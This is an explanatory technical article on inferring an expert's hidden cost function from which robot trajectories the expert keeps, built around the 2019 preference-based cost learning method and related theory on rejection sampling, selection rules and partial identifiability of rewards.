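# Inferring a hidden cost function from which trajectories an expert keeps

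## The problem and the ideas it rests on

Reward learning is the branch of machine learning that tries to work out what a person wants an automated agent to do when nobody has written the objective as a formula. People provide evidence by demonstrating a task, correcting a robot's motion, or stating which of two attempts they prefer. Selection is a sparser kind of evidence. An agent produces a batch of attempts, an expert keeps some and drops the rest, and a learning program has to use those choices to infer the expert's *cost*, a number the expert wants to be low.

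*Task Transfer by Preference-Based Cost Learning* (Jing, Ma and colleagues, 2019) introduced the main method for this problem. Its opening example is a multi-joint robot that can already move, but in any direction, while the expert wants it to move only forward. Moving in any direction is the *basic task*, for which demonstrations exist, and moving forward is the *target task*, for which there are none. The program first learns to imitate the demonstrations, so its runs also go in all directions. The expert reviews a batch of these runs and keeps the ones that go forward. The program then fits a cost function and a way of acting to the kept runs and generates a new batch for the expert to review. Each cycle is a *round* ("episode" in the paper), and the batch the expert chooses from is the *candidate pool*.

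The five authors worked at Tsinghua University and Tencent AI Lab, and the conference paper follows a preprint of the same title, Jing, Ma and colleagues (2018). They wanted to achieve task transfer, which means adapting behaviour learned on one task to a related one. Transfer methods of the time mostly needed either demonstrations of exactly the new task or a hand-coded cost for it, and both are inconvenient to obtain. The 2019 method still needs demonstrations of the basic task to get started, but it doesn't need a second set for the new task.

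### What the learner receives

The learner has the runs in the pool, since it generated them, and knows which ones the expert kept. It has no access to the cost, and the expert gives no scores or reasons and does not rank the kept runs. The learner also does not know the *selection rule*, which determines each run's *acceptance probability*, the probability that the expert keeps it. Feedback of this kind is called *selection-only feedback*.

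Jing and colleagues defend learning only from which trajectories an expert keeps by arguing that the expert's preference may be an abstract idea of good performance, which is hard to formalise as a cost function or express in numbers. This is plausible for the walking robot, since most people can recognise a forward run at a glance but few could say how much sideways drift cancels out a metre of progress.

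Other kinds of feedback carry different amounts of information, and a common framework makes them easier to compare. *Reward-rational (implicit) choice* (Jeon, Milli and Dragan, 2020) treats each piece of feedback as a choice from a set of options, in which the person picks approximately the best option under the reward they have in mind. Reward is the negative of cost. The table adds selection to three familiar types of feedback.

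| Feedback | What the person supplies | What follows about the cost if the person never errs |
|---|---|---|
| Demonstration | One complete run | It costs no more than any other run the person could have produced |
| Pairwise comparison | A choice between two runs | The chosen run costs no more than the other |
| Numerical rating | A number for one run | The run's place on a scale, so distances as well as order |
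| Selection only | A kept or dropped mark for each run in the pool | With a strict cut-off, every kept run costs no more than every dropped run |

The rating row follows the definition in *Reward Learning from Multiple Feedback Types* (2025), where a rating is a number from a fixed interval assigned to a single run.

A simple count, which comes from none of these papers, shows how much less an expert's selection reveals than ratings would. Ten runs form 45 pairs. An expert who keeps three of the ten by a strict cut-off orders 3 × 7 = 21 of those pairs and leaves the 24 pairs within the kept and dropped groups unordered. Ten ratings without ties would order all 45 pairs and also give the gaps between runs. The figure of 21 is generous because it assumes a strict cut-off. If chance plays a part in what the expert keeps, a kept run may well have a higher cost than a dropped one, and the marks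 change the odds for each pair without settling the order of any.

In *Multi-Modal, Multi-Environment Machine Teaching for Robust Reward Learning*, Larian, Lin and colleagues (2026) compared types of feedback by how much of the space of possible rewards each rules out. With five queries of each type in a small grid world, demonstrations ruled out the most, since a single one sets the demonstrated run above every alternative, while each comparison added only one constraint. With unlimited feedback, comparisons ruled out more than demonstrations, because they can rank any two runs, including two bad ones, whereas demonstrations only set the best runs above others from the same starting point. The study did not include selection. Like comparisons, selection can provide judgements of worse runs, at least in early rounds, because the pool contains mediocre and bad runs and the expert judges those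 too.

One advantage of selection over demonstration is that the learner knows the alternatives, which are the trajectories in the pool. A learner that interprets a demonstration has to guess which alternatives the person had in mind, and Jeon and colleagues warn that a wrong guess can spoil the inference. With selection, the learner is instead uncertain about the rule the expert uses to decide what to keep. The most similar type of feedback in their survey is reward and punishment, where a person responds to a robot's run with +1 or −1. They interpret +1 as a judgement that the run is at least as good as the run the person expected, and the learner never observes that expectation. The decision to keep a trajectory likewise depends on a standard that the learner doesn't observe.

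Filtering runs is routine. The textbook *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (Gammelli, Lorenzetti and colleagues, 2026) describes a standard recipe in which a program ranks recorded runs by their total under a known reward, keeps the top few per cent and trains on those. In the problem covered here, the expert does the filtering and the reward is unknown.

### Trajectories, policies and cost

The usual mathematical setting is the *Markov decision process*. At each time step the agent is in some *state* s (for the robot, its position, joint angles and speeds) and takes an *action* a (the torques on its joints). The environment then moves to state s′ with probability T(s′ | s, a), which depends only on the current state and action. The starting state is drawn from a distribution μ. A *policy* π(a | s) gives the probability that the agent takes action a in state s.

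A *trajectory*, written τ, is one complete run, set down as its sequence of states and actions. Gleave and Toyer (2022), in *A Primer on Maximum Causal Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, give its probability as a product over the steps:

p(τ) = μ(s₀) × π(a₀ | s₀) × T(s₁ | s₀, a₀) × π(a₁ | s₁) × T(s₂ | s₁, a₁) × …

The policy supplies the π factors and the environment supplies the rest. A policy therefore determines a distribution over trajectories rather than a single trajectory, and that distribution also depends on chance in the environment. For example, a robot that always tries to walk forward will still sometimes slip. The distribution is the natural object to study for selection because the expert only sees samples from it. The *current distribution* p_i is the one from which round i draws its candidates, and the *target distribution* p_tar is the one the expert would want.

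The cost assigns a number c(s, a) to each step, and the cost of a trajectory is the sum:

C(τ) = c(s₀, a₀) + c(s₁, a₁) + c(s₂, a₂) + …

For the walking robot, c could be the negative of the forward distance covered in the step, so the run that gets furthest has the lowest total cost. Many treatments shrink later terms by a discount factor γ between 0 and 1, so that the near future counts for more. Jing and colleagues list γ in their setting but define the cost of a trajectory as the undiscounted sum.

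### From behaviour back to cost

Reinforcement learning starts from a known cost or reward and searches for a policy that performs well under it. *Inverse reinforcement learning* (IRL) infers a cost or reward from behaviour. *Behaviour cloning* instead copies the behaviour directly. Gammelli and colleagues illustrate the difference with a robot that has to cross a city quickly and has an expert's example routes. A cloned policy may learn to turn right at a particular junction, but it has no guidance at a junction the expert never visited. A learned reward, if roughly right, still applies there.

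An expert's behaviour does not uniquely determine the cost function. Ziebart, Maas and colleagues (2008), in *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, give the extreme case of a reward that is zero everywhere, which makes any behaviour optimal and is therefore consistent with every demonstration. Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, note that several reward functions often fit equally well even with infinite data.

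Ziebart and colleagues dealt with part of the ambiguity through a probability model. They described each path by features, such as miles of motorway and number of left turns, and required the model's average features to match those in the data. Many distributions over paths pass that test. From among them they took the one with the highest entropy, that is, the one that commits itself to no path beyond what the match requires. In a deterministic environment the answer has a simple form. Finn, Levine and Abbeel (2016), in *Guided Cost Learning*, write it in terms of cost:

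p(τ) = exp(−C(τ)) / Z

Z is the sum of exp(−C) over all possible trajectories, and dividing by it makes the probabilities add up to one. Trajectories of equal cost are equally likely, and the probability falls exponentially as the cost rises. The model assumes that the expert usually does well but sometimes does badly, which fits human data better than assuming that the expert never makes mistakes.

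In a made-up case with only two trajectories, a direct route has cost 1 and a detour has cost 3. Then exp(−1) ≈ 0.368 and exp(−3) ≈ 0.050, so Z ≈ 0.418, and the model gives the direct route a probability of 0.88 and the detour 0.12. Adding 10 to both costs leaves these probabilities unchanged, because they depend only on the gap of 2. Doubling the costs to 2 and 6 raises the direct route's probability to 0.98, so the scale of the cost also expresses how consistently the expert behaves. Inference reverses this calculation. A learner that sees the direct route on 88 per cent of runs takes the logarithm of 88/12 and recovers a gap of about 2.

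The model has some support as a description of people. Ziebart and colleagues fitted it to over 100,000 miles of driving by 25 taxi drivers around Pittsburgh and tested it on 7,403 trips they had held back. The model's most likely route shared 78.8 per cent of its distance with the route the driver took, against 72.4 per cent for a model that predicted the fastest route. These results are for people driving, so they don't show whether people who pick runs from a pool follow a similar exponential law.

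The simple form also ignores chance in the environment. Gleave and Toyer prove it for environments where each action has one certain outcome and the starting state is fixed, and they use an example of a risky shortcut to show what goes wrong elsewhere. In a version with the numbers above, the direct route works only half the time, at cost 1, and otherwise ends in an accident that costs 100, while the detour is safe and still costs 3. Multiplying each exp(−C) by the probability that the environment responds as it does in that trajectory doesn't fix the problem, because the formula still in effect treats good luck as something the agent can choose. The lucky shortcut gets a weight of 0.5 × 0.368 ≈ 0.184, the detour 0.050 and the accident practically nothing, so the model gives the lucky shortcut a probability of 79 per cent. No policy can achieve that, since even an agent that always attempts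 the shortcut succeeds at most half the time. Each attempt also costs 50.5 on average, against 3 for the detour.

A later variant, maximum causal entropy, avoids the error by conditioning each decision only on what the agent could know at that moment. Jing and colleagues use the simple form. They assume a stationary environment, one whose transition probabilities stay the same over time, but its transitions can still be random. Their theory is therefore best justified where actions have predictable results.

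### Rejection sampling

The remaining ingredient comes from statistics and has nothing to do with robots. *Rejection sampling* is a way to obtain samples from one distribution, p, when it is only practical to draw from another, q. The procedure draws a candidate x from q and keeps it with probability

p(x) / (M × q(x))

where M is a constant large enough that this never exceeds one. Otherwise it throws x away and draws again. The chance that a draw produces x *and* that x survives is q(x) times this fraction, which is p(x)/M. The q has cancelled. Survivors therefore occur in proportion to p, exactly as if they had come from p in the first place.

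Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a robot walks forward, backward, left and right with probability 0.25 each, and we want a collection of runs in which 70 per cent go forward and 10 per cent go in each other direction. M, the largest ratio of wanted to actual probability, is 0.7/0.25 = 2.8. Forward runs are kept with probability 1 and the others with probability 1/7. Out of 1,000 runs, we keep all 250 forward ones and about 107 of the other 750, so forward runs make up 250 out of 357, or 70 per cent. Discarding runs has changed the distribution without altering any run or teaching the robot anything.

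On average, it takes M draws to get one survivor, and M grows as the two distributions become more different. If the robot chose uniformly among 360 headings and only one were acceptable, it would discard an average of 359 runs in every 360. q must also give some probability to every run that p does, because discarding runs from a robot that never walks forward can't produce a forward run. Jing and colleagues impose the same condition on their candidate pool. They also expect too few runs to survive a selection, so their method learns the distribution of the survivors and draws new candidates from it before the expert chooses again.

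The 2019 method's central modelling step is to treat the expert as the accept-or-reject part of this procedure, with p_i in place of q and p_tar in place of p. In ordinary rejection sampling, the statistician can evaluate both distributions, at least up to a constant, and calculates each acceptance probability from them. The learner in the 2019 method has only the kept and dropped runs, and must infer the target distribution from them.

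## Modelling the expert's choice as rejection sampling

Jing and colleagues describe both distributions with the exponential form from maximum entropy IRL. The learner's current runs follow p_i(τ) = exp(−C_i(τ)) / Z_i, where C_i is the cost that would account for its present behaviour. The runs the expert wants follow p_tar(τ) = exp(−C_tar(τ)) / Z_tar. Putting these into the rejection-sampling formula gives the probability that the expert keeps a run:

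p_sel(τ) = p_tar(τ) / (M × p_i(τ)) = Z_i / (M × Z_tar) × exp(−(C_tar(τ) − C_i(τ)))

The fraction in front is the same for every trajectory, so only the difference between the two costs separates one trajectory from another. The paper calls this difference the *hidden cost*:

C_h(τ) = C_tar(τ) − C_i(τ)

The same subtraction works step by step, with c_h(s, a) = c_tar(s, a) − c_i(s, a). As in ordinary rejection sampling, multiplying p_i by the acceptance probability gives the distribution of the kept trajectories, up to a constant. With ∝ for "is proportional to", it is

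p_i(τ) × p_sel(τ) ∝ exp(−C_i(τ)) × exp(−C_h(τ)) = exp(−C_tar(τ))

C_i cancels, so the kept trajectories follow p_tar after a single selection, whatever the learner was doing before, provided that a suitable M exists.

An invented robot that can make only three runs illustrates the formula. It goes sideways 50 per cent of the time, diagonally 30 per cent and forward 20 per cent. The expert wants mostly forward runs. The largest ratio of target to current probability is 3, so M = 3. The hidden costs in the table are calculated with both Z's set to 1.

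| | Sideways | Diagonal | Forward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Current probability, p_0 | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.2 |
| Target probability, p_tar | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.6 |
| Ratio p_tar / p_0 | 0.2 | 1 | 3 |
| Hidden cost | 1.61 | 0 | −1.10 |
| Acceptance probability | 0.067 | 0.333 | 1 |
| Expected number in a pool of 30 | 15 | 9 | 6 |
| Expected number kept | 1 | 3 | 6 |

The expert keeps ten runs out of 30, and they stand in the proportions 10, 30 and 60 per cent, exactly the target.

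The hidden cost measures how far the learner's behaviour is from the target, so it changes as the learner changes. It differs from C_tar, the cost the expert has in mind. Diagonal runs, for example, have a higher target cost than forward ones, but their hidden cost is zero because the robot already makes them as often as the expert wants. Jing and colleagues remark that a lower average hidden cost means the current distribution is closer to the target one, and a short calculation confirms this. Averaged over the pool, C_h equals, up to a constant, the *Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence* of p_i from p_tar, a standard measure of the difference between two distributions that is zero only when they match. For the robot, this divergence is 0.59 before the selection and zero once the learner reproduces the kept runs.

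### What the expert would have to know

Suppose the robot learns to imitate the kept runs perfectly. Its second pool then contains 10 per cent sideways, 30 per cent diagonal and 60 per cent forward runs. Every ratio of target to current probability is now 1, so the formula gives all three kinds the same acceptance probability. If M drops to its new minimum of 1, the expert should keep everything, and if M stays at 3, the expert should keep a third of each kind. Either way, the expert must accept sideways runs at the same rate as forward ones, after rejecting 93 per cent of sideways runs in the previous round, even though the expert's goal and the sideways run itself are unchanged and only the run's frequency in the pool is different.

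The formula can reverse the expert's preferences. If the robot overshoots and goes forward 80 per cent of the time, diagonally 15 per cent and sideways 5 per cent, the ratios become 0.75, 2 and 2. The expert should then keep every sideways run and drop more than half of the forward ones, to bring the forward share down to 60 per cent. Jing and colleagues introduce the formula by supposing that the expert means to keep trajectories with a lower cost on the target task, but the formula favours those trajectories only when the robot produces them less often than it should.

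An expert who follows the formula must therefore know, in effect, the learner's own distribution. With three kinds of run, the expert can count each kind and choose runs to make up the desired mix. Real trajectories are sequences of continuous positions and torques, so no two are identical. Instead of counting, the expert would have to judge how densely the learner's runs are distributed around each one.

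Computer programs that use the formula have to estimate these quantities explicitly. In *Discriminator Rejection Sampling*, Azadi, Olsson and colleagues (2018) filtered pictures from an image generator so that those they kept would look more like real photographs. They trained a classifier to tell real pictures from generated ones, used it to estimate the ratio p_tar/p_i, and took the largest ratio among 10,000 generated samples as M. Before they adjusted the formula, 98.9 per cent of the pictures had an acceptance probability below one in 10,000, so they added a constant that let a workable share through but made the method approximate. In a simple test with points in 25 clusters, filtering still raised the share of good samples from 70 to 90 per cent without losing any clusters. Azadi and colleagues had thousands of real photographs as samples from the target distribution, but the learner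 in the 2019 method has no such samples for its new task.

MacGlashan, Ho and colleagues (2017) showed in *Interactive Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback* that people adjust their feedback to what a learner has been doing. Online workers trained a virtual dog to reach a goal quickly without crossing certain cells, rating each step from −50 to 50. In the last of three runs, every dog took the same mediocre route, which was safe but not the shortest. People whose dog had previously run straight through the forbidden cells rated the first step of that route +9.8 on average. The average was −18.3 among people whose dog had already been taking the mediocre route, and −10.8 among those whose dog had been taking the best route.

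The results only partly match the formula. The first two groups rated the mediocre route as a formula based on frequency would predict, favouring it when it was new and marking it down when the dog took it every time. But people also marked it down when it was new to a dog that had been taking the best route. They seem to have compared the step with the quality of the dog's earlier behaviour, which frequency doesn't explain. The evidence is also indirect, because people rated single steps rather than choosing whole runs from a pool. MacGlashan and colleagues acknowledge a similar difficulty in their own model of feedback. A trainer would need to "peer inside" the learner to follow the model exactly, but in practice can only estimate the learner's policy by watching.

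### Three selection rules

The 2019 paper's formula, the *relative rule*, makes acceptance proportional to p_tar/p_i and recomputes the ratio whenever the learner changes. An expert might instead use a *fixed-gap rule*, comparing each run with the basic task throughout and keeping it with probability proportional to exp(−(C_tar − C_b)), where C_b is the cost of the basic task. Or the expert might use a *cost-only rule*, considering only how good a run is and keeping it with probability proportional to exp(−C_tar).

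Multiplying each rule by p_i gives the distribution of the kept runs. In the table, the robot starts from p_b, the distribution for the basic task, and each rule is scaled so that the expert always keeps the best run. Probabilities and percentages are listed in the order sideways, diagonal, forward.

| Rule | Kept runs follow, after rescaling | Acceptance in round one | Kept runs in round one |
|---|---|---|---|
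| Relative | p_tar | 0.067, 0.333, 1 | 10%, 30%, 60% |
| Fixed-gap | p_i × p_tar / p_b | 0.067, 0.333, 1 | 10%, 30%, 60% |
| Cost-only | p_i × p_tar | 0.167, 0.5, 1 | 19%, 35%, 46% |

The relative and fixed-gap rules are identical in round one because the current distribution is still that of the basic task, so data from that round cannot distinguish them. They differ in round two, when the relative rule accepts all runs equally. The fixed-gap rule still rejects 93 per cent of sideways runs, which raises the forward share to 85 per cent, above its target.

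Jing and colleagues are inconsistent about which of these rules their expert follows. Their equation for the acceptance probability subtracts C_i, the cost of the current distribution, which is the relative rule. In their experiments, a computer program stands in for the expert, and they define its hidden cost as C_tar − C_b, which is the fixed-gap rule. In the same passage, they write that the program's selection probability follows the earlier equation. Both statements can be true in the first round, but not once the learner's behaviour has changed in later rounds.

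Even in the first round, the two rules agree only if the initial runs follow exp(−C_b)/Z_b. Those runs came from a policy that Jing and colleagues trained with proximal policy optimisation, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm. This algorithm trains a policy to achieve a low cost, not to match any particular exponential distribution, so the agreement is probably approximate.

The cost-only rule is perhaps the most natural of the three for a person. Jing and colleagues ask experts to choose their most preferred samples, and someone following that instruction has no reason to consider how often the learner produces each kind of run. But the mix of runs the expert keeps then depends on the mix in the pool. In the example, the forward share rises from 20 to 46 per cent, short of the intended 60, because the original surplus of sideways runs carries over into the kept set. A learner that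 assumed the relative rule would infer that the expert wants 2.4 forward runs for every sideways one, when the expert wants six.

The cost-only rule also appears in research on image generators. In *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Curated Data Provably Optimize Human Preferences*, Ferbach, Bertrand and colleagues (2024) studied services that offer a user several pictures and later train on the ones users pick. They model a user as picking one of K pictures with probability proportional to exp(r), where r is the picture's reward. They prove that as K grows, the distribution of picked pictures approaches the generator's current distribution multiplied by exp(r) and rescaled. This is the cost-only rule, since reward is the negative of cost.

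A small K weakens the effect, because a user can only choose among K candidates. If the expert in the robot example saw two runs at a time and chose one in this way, the forward share would reach only 29 per cent. *Convergence and Stability Analysis of Self-Consuming Generative Models with Heterogeneous Human Curation* (Zhao, Fu and Pham, 2025) extends the model to choosers who differ from one another and choose noisily. With many candidates, an average of exp(reward plus noise) replaces exp(r), so noise with the same distribution for every candidate cancels out.

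Ferbach and colleagues also point out a link with reinforcement learning from human feedback, a common way of tuning language models. That method optimizes a distribution for high reward, with a penalty for moving away from the original model, measured by KL divergence. One round of cost-only selection from a large pool gives the same distribution as this method when reward and penalty have equal weight. A cost-only expert therefore compromises between the target cost and the learner's existing behaviour, even without intending to.

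### What the pool must contain

The relative rule is possible only if some finite M makes M × p_i(τ) at least as large as p_tar(τ) for every trajectory τ. (The paper writes a strict inequality, but equality also works.) This *support condition* includes the requirement from ordinary rejection sampling that the learner has some chance of producing every trajectory the expert might want.

One task in the 2019 paper nearly violates the condition. In the basic task, a robot arm may reach for either of two targets, and in the target task it must reach the point midway between them. Selecting among runs that end at either target cannot produce one that ends in the middle, so the learner depends on stray runs that end between the two. Such runs may be possible but missing from the pool. If one run in 1,000 ends near the middle, a pool of 100 will contain none about 90% of the time.

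The same limit applies to language models when a program generates several answers and selects among them. *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?* (2025) proves a lower bound on the shortfall of any such procedure when its estimate of the reward is imperfect. The bound depends on *coverage*, roughly how much probability the original model gives to the answers a better model would choose.

Even when the learner can produce every desirable run, M may not exist, because the ratio p_tar/p_i can grow without limit. Suppose a policy draws a torque a from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, while the target policy's distribution has mean 1 and the same standard deviation. The ratio is exp(a − ½), which exceeds any M for a large enough torque. This matters for Jing and colleagues' 2019 method, which uses policies with normally distributed actions. A physical cap on the torque ensures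 that M exists, but M can still be large. With a cap of 3, it is already about 12 for a single step.

Block and Polyanskiy (2023), in *The Sample Complexity of Approximate Rejection Sampling*, show that without such a bound it can be impossible to obtain even one sample that follows the target exactly. A sampler may still be able to approximate the target by choosing a finite M and accepting every candidate whose ratio exceeds it. *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment* (2026) explains that the candidates the target favours most then come out less often than they should. If the expert in the robot example uses M = 2, the formula gives a probability of 1.5 for keeping forward runs, so the expert can only keep them all. The kept set is then 12.5 per cent sideways, 37.5 per cent diagonal and 50 per cent forward. The expert keeps 40 per cent of the pool instead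 of a third, but the forward share is ten percentage points too low.

### How M grows with the length of a run

The expert accepts one candidate in M on average, so the expected number of rejections before an acceptance is M − 1, not M as Jing and colleagues describe it. With M = 3, the expert rejects two runs on average for each one kept. Block and Polyanskiy bound the probability that the expert accepts none of n candidates by exp(−n/M). This is negligible for 30 candidates and M = 3, but M can be far larger for long runs.

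In the product that gives a trajectory's probability, the starting probability and the environment's responses are the same whichever policy is in control, so they cancel in the ratio:

p_tar(τ) / p_i(τ) = π_tar(a₀ | s₀) / π_i(a₀ | s₀) × π_tar(a₁ | s₁) / π_i(a₁ | s₁) × …

This cancellation assumes that some policy π_tar produces the target distribution, but in a random environment the exponential form doesn't guarantee that such a policy exists. In the earlier example, the form gave a lucky shortcut 79 per cent of the probability, though the shortcut works only half the time. An expert can still produce a kept set with those proportions by discarding accidents. But a learner that imitates the kept runs will attempt the shortcut 79 per cent of the time and have an accident on half of those attempts. Its next pool will not follow p_tar, even if the expert selected perfectly and the learner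 copied every decision.

Because the ratio is a product, small differences compound. Suppose the robot steps forward or sideways with equal probability at each of 100 steps, and the target policy steps forward 55 per cent of the time. The ratio for a forward step is 0.55/0.5 = 1.1. For a run made up entirely of forward steps it is 1.1¹⁰⁰, so M is about 13,800. Jing and colleagues generated 1,000 candidates per round for their simpler tasks and 5,000 for the two harder ones. With this M, an expert who followed the formula exactly would have a 93 per cent chance of keeping none of 1,000 candidates, and about a 70 per cent chance of keeping none of 5,000.

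The same growth occurs in a related problem, estimating how well one policy would perform from runs recorded under another. The usual estimate weights each run by the same product of ratios. *Breaking the Curse of Horizon* (2018) named this difficulty the "curse of horizon", where the horizon is the length of a run. In a worked example in *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026), the variance of the weight rises from 2.8 for runs of four steps to 5.8 billion for runs of 64 steps.

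The KL divergence, this time of p_tar from p_i, is a lower bound on log M. The divergence is the average of log(p_tar/p_i) over runs drawn from the target, and log M is the largest value of that logarithm, so log M can't be smaller than the divergence. *Rényi Divergence and Kullback-Leibler Divergence* (van Erven and Harremoës, 2012) places the KL divergence and log M in one family of divergences and proves that each adds up over independent steps. In the three-run example the divergence is 0.50 and log M is 1.10, so the bound is fairly close.

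For the 100-step robot, the divergence is again about 0.50 but log M is 9.5, because M has to allow for a run of 100 forward steps in a row, which neither policy will ever produce in practice. An expert who used M = 10 and kept every run whose ratio was above 10 would keep almost one run in ten. The share of any group of runs in the kept set would be off by about four percentage points at most, since only about 4 per cent of the target policy's runs have a ratio above 10. This fits Block and Polyanskiy's main result, that the number of candidates needed for a good approximation depends on averaged measures such as the KL divergence, and that the largest ratio matters only for exact sampling. Approximating saves the most candidates when the two policies are already similar. Even an approximate selection needs an enormous pool when the target task is very different from the basic one, or when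 the runs are very long, since the divergence grows in proportion to the number of steps.

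## What the choices can and cannot reveal about the cost

As with demonstrations, several cost functions can fit an expert's selections equally well, even if the learner knows every acceptance probability exactly. The cost is then only *partially identifiable*.

How much the choices reveal about the cost depends on what the learner knows about the selection rule. In the three-run example, the expert keeps 1 in 15 sideways runs, 1 in 3 diagonal runs and every forward run. Each row of the next table, also invented, pairs a cost function with a rule that gives exactly these acceptance probabilities. C is the cost the rule depends on, which is the hidden cost under the relative rule and the target cost under the cost-only rule.

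| Cost function | Sideways | Diagonal | Forward | Acceptance probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 2.71 | 1.10 | 0 | exp(−C) |
| Shifted | 3.71 | 2.10 | 1 | exp(1 − C) |
| Halved | 1.35 | 0.55 | 0 | exp(−2C) |
| Stretched | 14 | 2 | 0 | 1/(1 + C) |
| Reversed | 0 | 1.61 | 2.71 | exp(C)/15 |
| Indifferent | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1/15, 1/3 or 1, depending only on direction |

### Four levels of knowledge about the rule

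Suppose first that the learner knows the acceptance probability is proportional to exp(−C). Taking the negative logarithms of the three probabilities gives 2.71, 1.10 and 0, which match the original cost. The shifted cost fits too, because the learner doesn't know the constant of proportionality, which depends on the unknown target in the formula of Jing and colleagues. The learner can therefore determine the cost only up to an additive constant, which doesn't affect comparisons between policies.

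In the rule exp(−βC), the sharpness β represents the expert's consistency separately from the cost C. If β is unknown, the data determine only the product βC, so the halved cost with β = 2 fits as well as the original with β = 1. The learner therefore cannot recover the scale of the cost or its constant. Changing the scale doesn't change which policy has the lowest average cost, but it does change the target distribution. Under the relative rule, the same selections imply a target with 60 per cent forward runs if β is 1 and 40 per cent if β is 2. Scale also matters if the learner has to add the cost to another one with fixed units, such as energy use. One known cost difference would be enough to determine the scale. For example, if the learner knew that a diagonal run costs the expert 0.55 more than a forward one, β would have to be 2.

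A weaker assumption is that the expert keeps lower-cost runs more often, by some unknown formula. The stretched cost then also fits the observed probabilities, as do any other three numbers in the same order, because some decreasing formula will always turn them into those probabilities. The choices therefore reveal only the order of the costs, which is enough to choose between two runs but may not be enough to choose between policies whose results depend on chance. Suppose one policy always goes diagonally, while another goes forward three times in four and sideways otherwise. The second policy's average cost is lower than the first's under the original cost (0.68 against 1.10) but higher under the stretched cost (3.5 against 2).

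Without any information about the rule, the learner can't even recover the order. The expert may dislike forward runs and keep them anyway, as in the reversed row, or may have no preference and select by habit, as in the indifferent row.

### Separating preferences from the way people act on them

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, proved a general version of this last result for inverse reinforcement learning. They describe a person by a reward function and a *planner*, which turns the reward into a policy and contains all the person's rationality and biases. The learner sees only the policy. For any policy and any reward function, some planner turns that reward into that policy, because a planner can produce the same policy whatever the reward. The same proof works for selection, with the rule in place of the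 planner, because a rule can ignore the cost and keep each run at the observed rate.

A common remedy is to prefer the simplest explanation. Armstrong and Mindermann measured simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes the planner and the reward, and found that this doesn't help. Any planner and reward that fit the policy must together contain enough information to reproduce it. Given the policy, it takes very little extra code to describe a planner that ignores rewards and a reward of zero, so this empty explanation is among the shortest available. It also takes very little extra code to reverse the sign of the reward and make the planner pursue the opposite of the reward it receives, so simplicity can't distinguish a person's preferences from their exact opposite.

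Armstrong and Mindermann conjecture that a realistic account of a person is longer than the empty ones, because it has to include details such as why irrelevant numbers affect what people will pay for chocolate more than what they will pay for wine. The results on simplicity also assume a programming language in which operations such as changing a sign are short. The basic impossibility depends on neither the conjecture nor this assumption, and observing the same person in more environments doesn't necessarily remove it. For any policy the learner adopts, there is a reward function under which its shortfall is at least half the largest possible.

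These results apply to a learner that assumes nothing about how people act on their preferences. In the robot example, the modest assumption that the expert keeps lower-cost runs more often rules out both the reversed and the indifferent cost and determines the whole order. Armstrong and Mindermann hope that minimal assumptions about the planner and the reward will let a learner infer the rest from data. They describe one approach as promising, which Shah, Gundotra and colleagues later published in *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases* (2019). It starts from a planner that is rational apart from random errors and adapts it to fit a person's systematic mistakes.

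Another option is to learn the planner from tasks where the reward is known. For selection, the expert could choose runs for a task with a known cost, such as crossing a room in the fewest seconds. The learner would estimate the acceptance probability at each cost and apply that curve to the new task. With enough data, this would distinguish exp(−C) from 1/(1 + C). The method still assumes that the expert uses the same curve for both tasks, which selections on the new task alone can't confirm.

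### From whole runs to single steps

The learner usually needs a cost for each step, and many per-step costs add up to the same totals. Skalse and colleagues worked out how much of a per-step reward several kinds of feedback leave open. An important part of the answer is *potential shaping*. Written for costs that may depend on the next state s′ as well, it is

c′(s, a, s′) = c(s, a, s′) + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

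The *potential* Φ assigns a number to each state, and that number is zero for states where a run ends. Over a whole run, every intermediate potential is added once and subtracted once, so the total changes only by −Φ(s₀), where s₀ is the starting state.

In a made-up example, a delivery robot starts at a door and has to reach a charger. It can go left through the kitchen or right through the hall. Potentials not listed in the table are zero, and there is no discounting.

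| Step | True cost | Shaped, Φ(kitchen) = 2 | Shaped, Φ(kitchen) = 2 and Φ(door) = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left, door to kitchen | 1 | 3 | −2 |
| Kitchen to charger | 3 | 1 | 1 |
| **Total through the kitchen** | **4** | **4** | **−1** |
| Right, door to hall | 2 | 2 | −3 |
| Hall to charger | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| **Total through the hall** | **3** | **3** | **−2** |

A learner that knows the exact total reward of every possible run can determine the per-step reward up to *zero-initial* shaping, in which the potential is zero at every starting state (Theorem 3.7 in the paper by Skalse and colleagues). For example, the middle set of costs in the table moves cost from the kitchen to the door without changing either total.

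In Theorem 3.9, people compare pairs of runs and make errors according to an exponential law. Their choices determine the reward up to *k-initial* shaping, in which the potential has the same value k at every starting state. The last column shows an example with k = 5, where both totals fall by 5. The value has to be the same at every start because the shaping could otherwise change people's choices. If the robot could also start on a porch with a potential of zero, the totals for runs from the door would fall relative to those for runs from the porch.

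Under Theorem 3.11, comparisons without errors cannot distinguish reward functions that differ only by k-initial shaping, multiplication of all rewards by a positive number, or both. In some environments, they cannot distinguish certain other reward functions either.

All three theorems also leave open the reward of *unreachable transitions*, which are steps that no run from a starting state can include. If the building has a cellar behind a locked door, any cost for moving around the cellar fits the data. With selection, the data in practice also leave open the cost anywhere that the learner's current policy never visits.

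Skalse and colleagues did not analyse selection, but one of their lemmas applies to it. By that lemma, two per-step rewards give totals that differ by the same constant on every run if and only if k-initial shaping and changes to unreachable steps turn one into the other. If the expert keeps runs by a known exponential rule, the choices reveal total costs up to a constant, which leaves the same ambiguity as Theorem 3.9. Knowing the constant would reduce this to the ambiguity of Theorem 3.7, while not knowing the rule's sharpness would leave the scale of the costs ambiguous too. If the rule is decreasing but otherwise unknown, the choices reveal the order of the runs, as in Theorem 3.11.

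The lemma assumes discounting and infinite runs, although a run may stay forever in a final state with zero reward. Jing and colleagues use undiscounted sums, for which the cancellation still works if every run ends in a state with zero potential. If a time limit cuts runs off in states with nonzero potential, the potential of the last state stays in the total. Shaping that gives these last states different potentials then changes the totals and becomes detectable.

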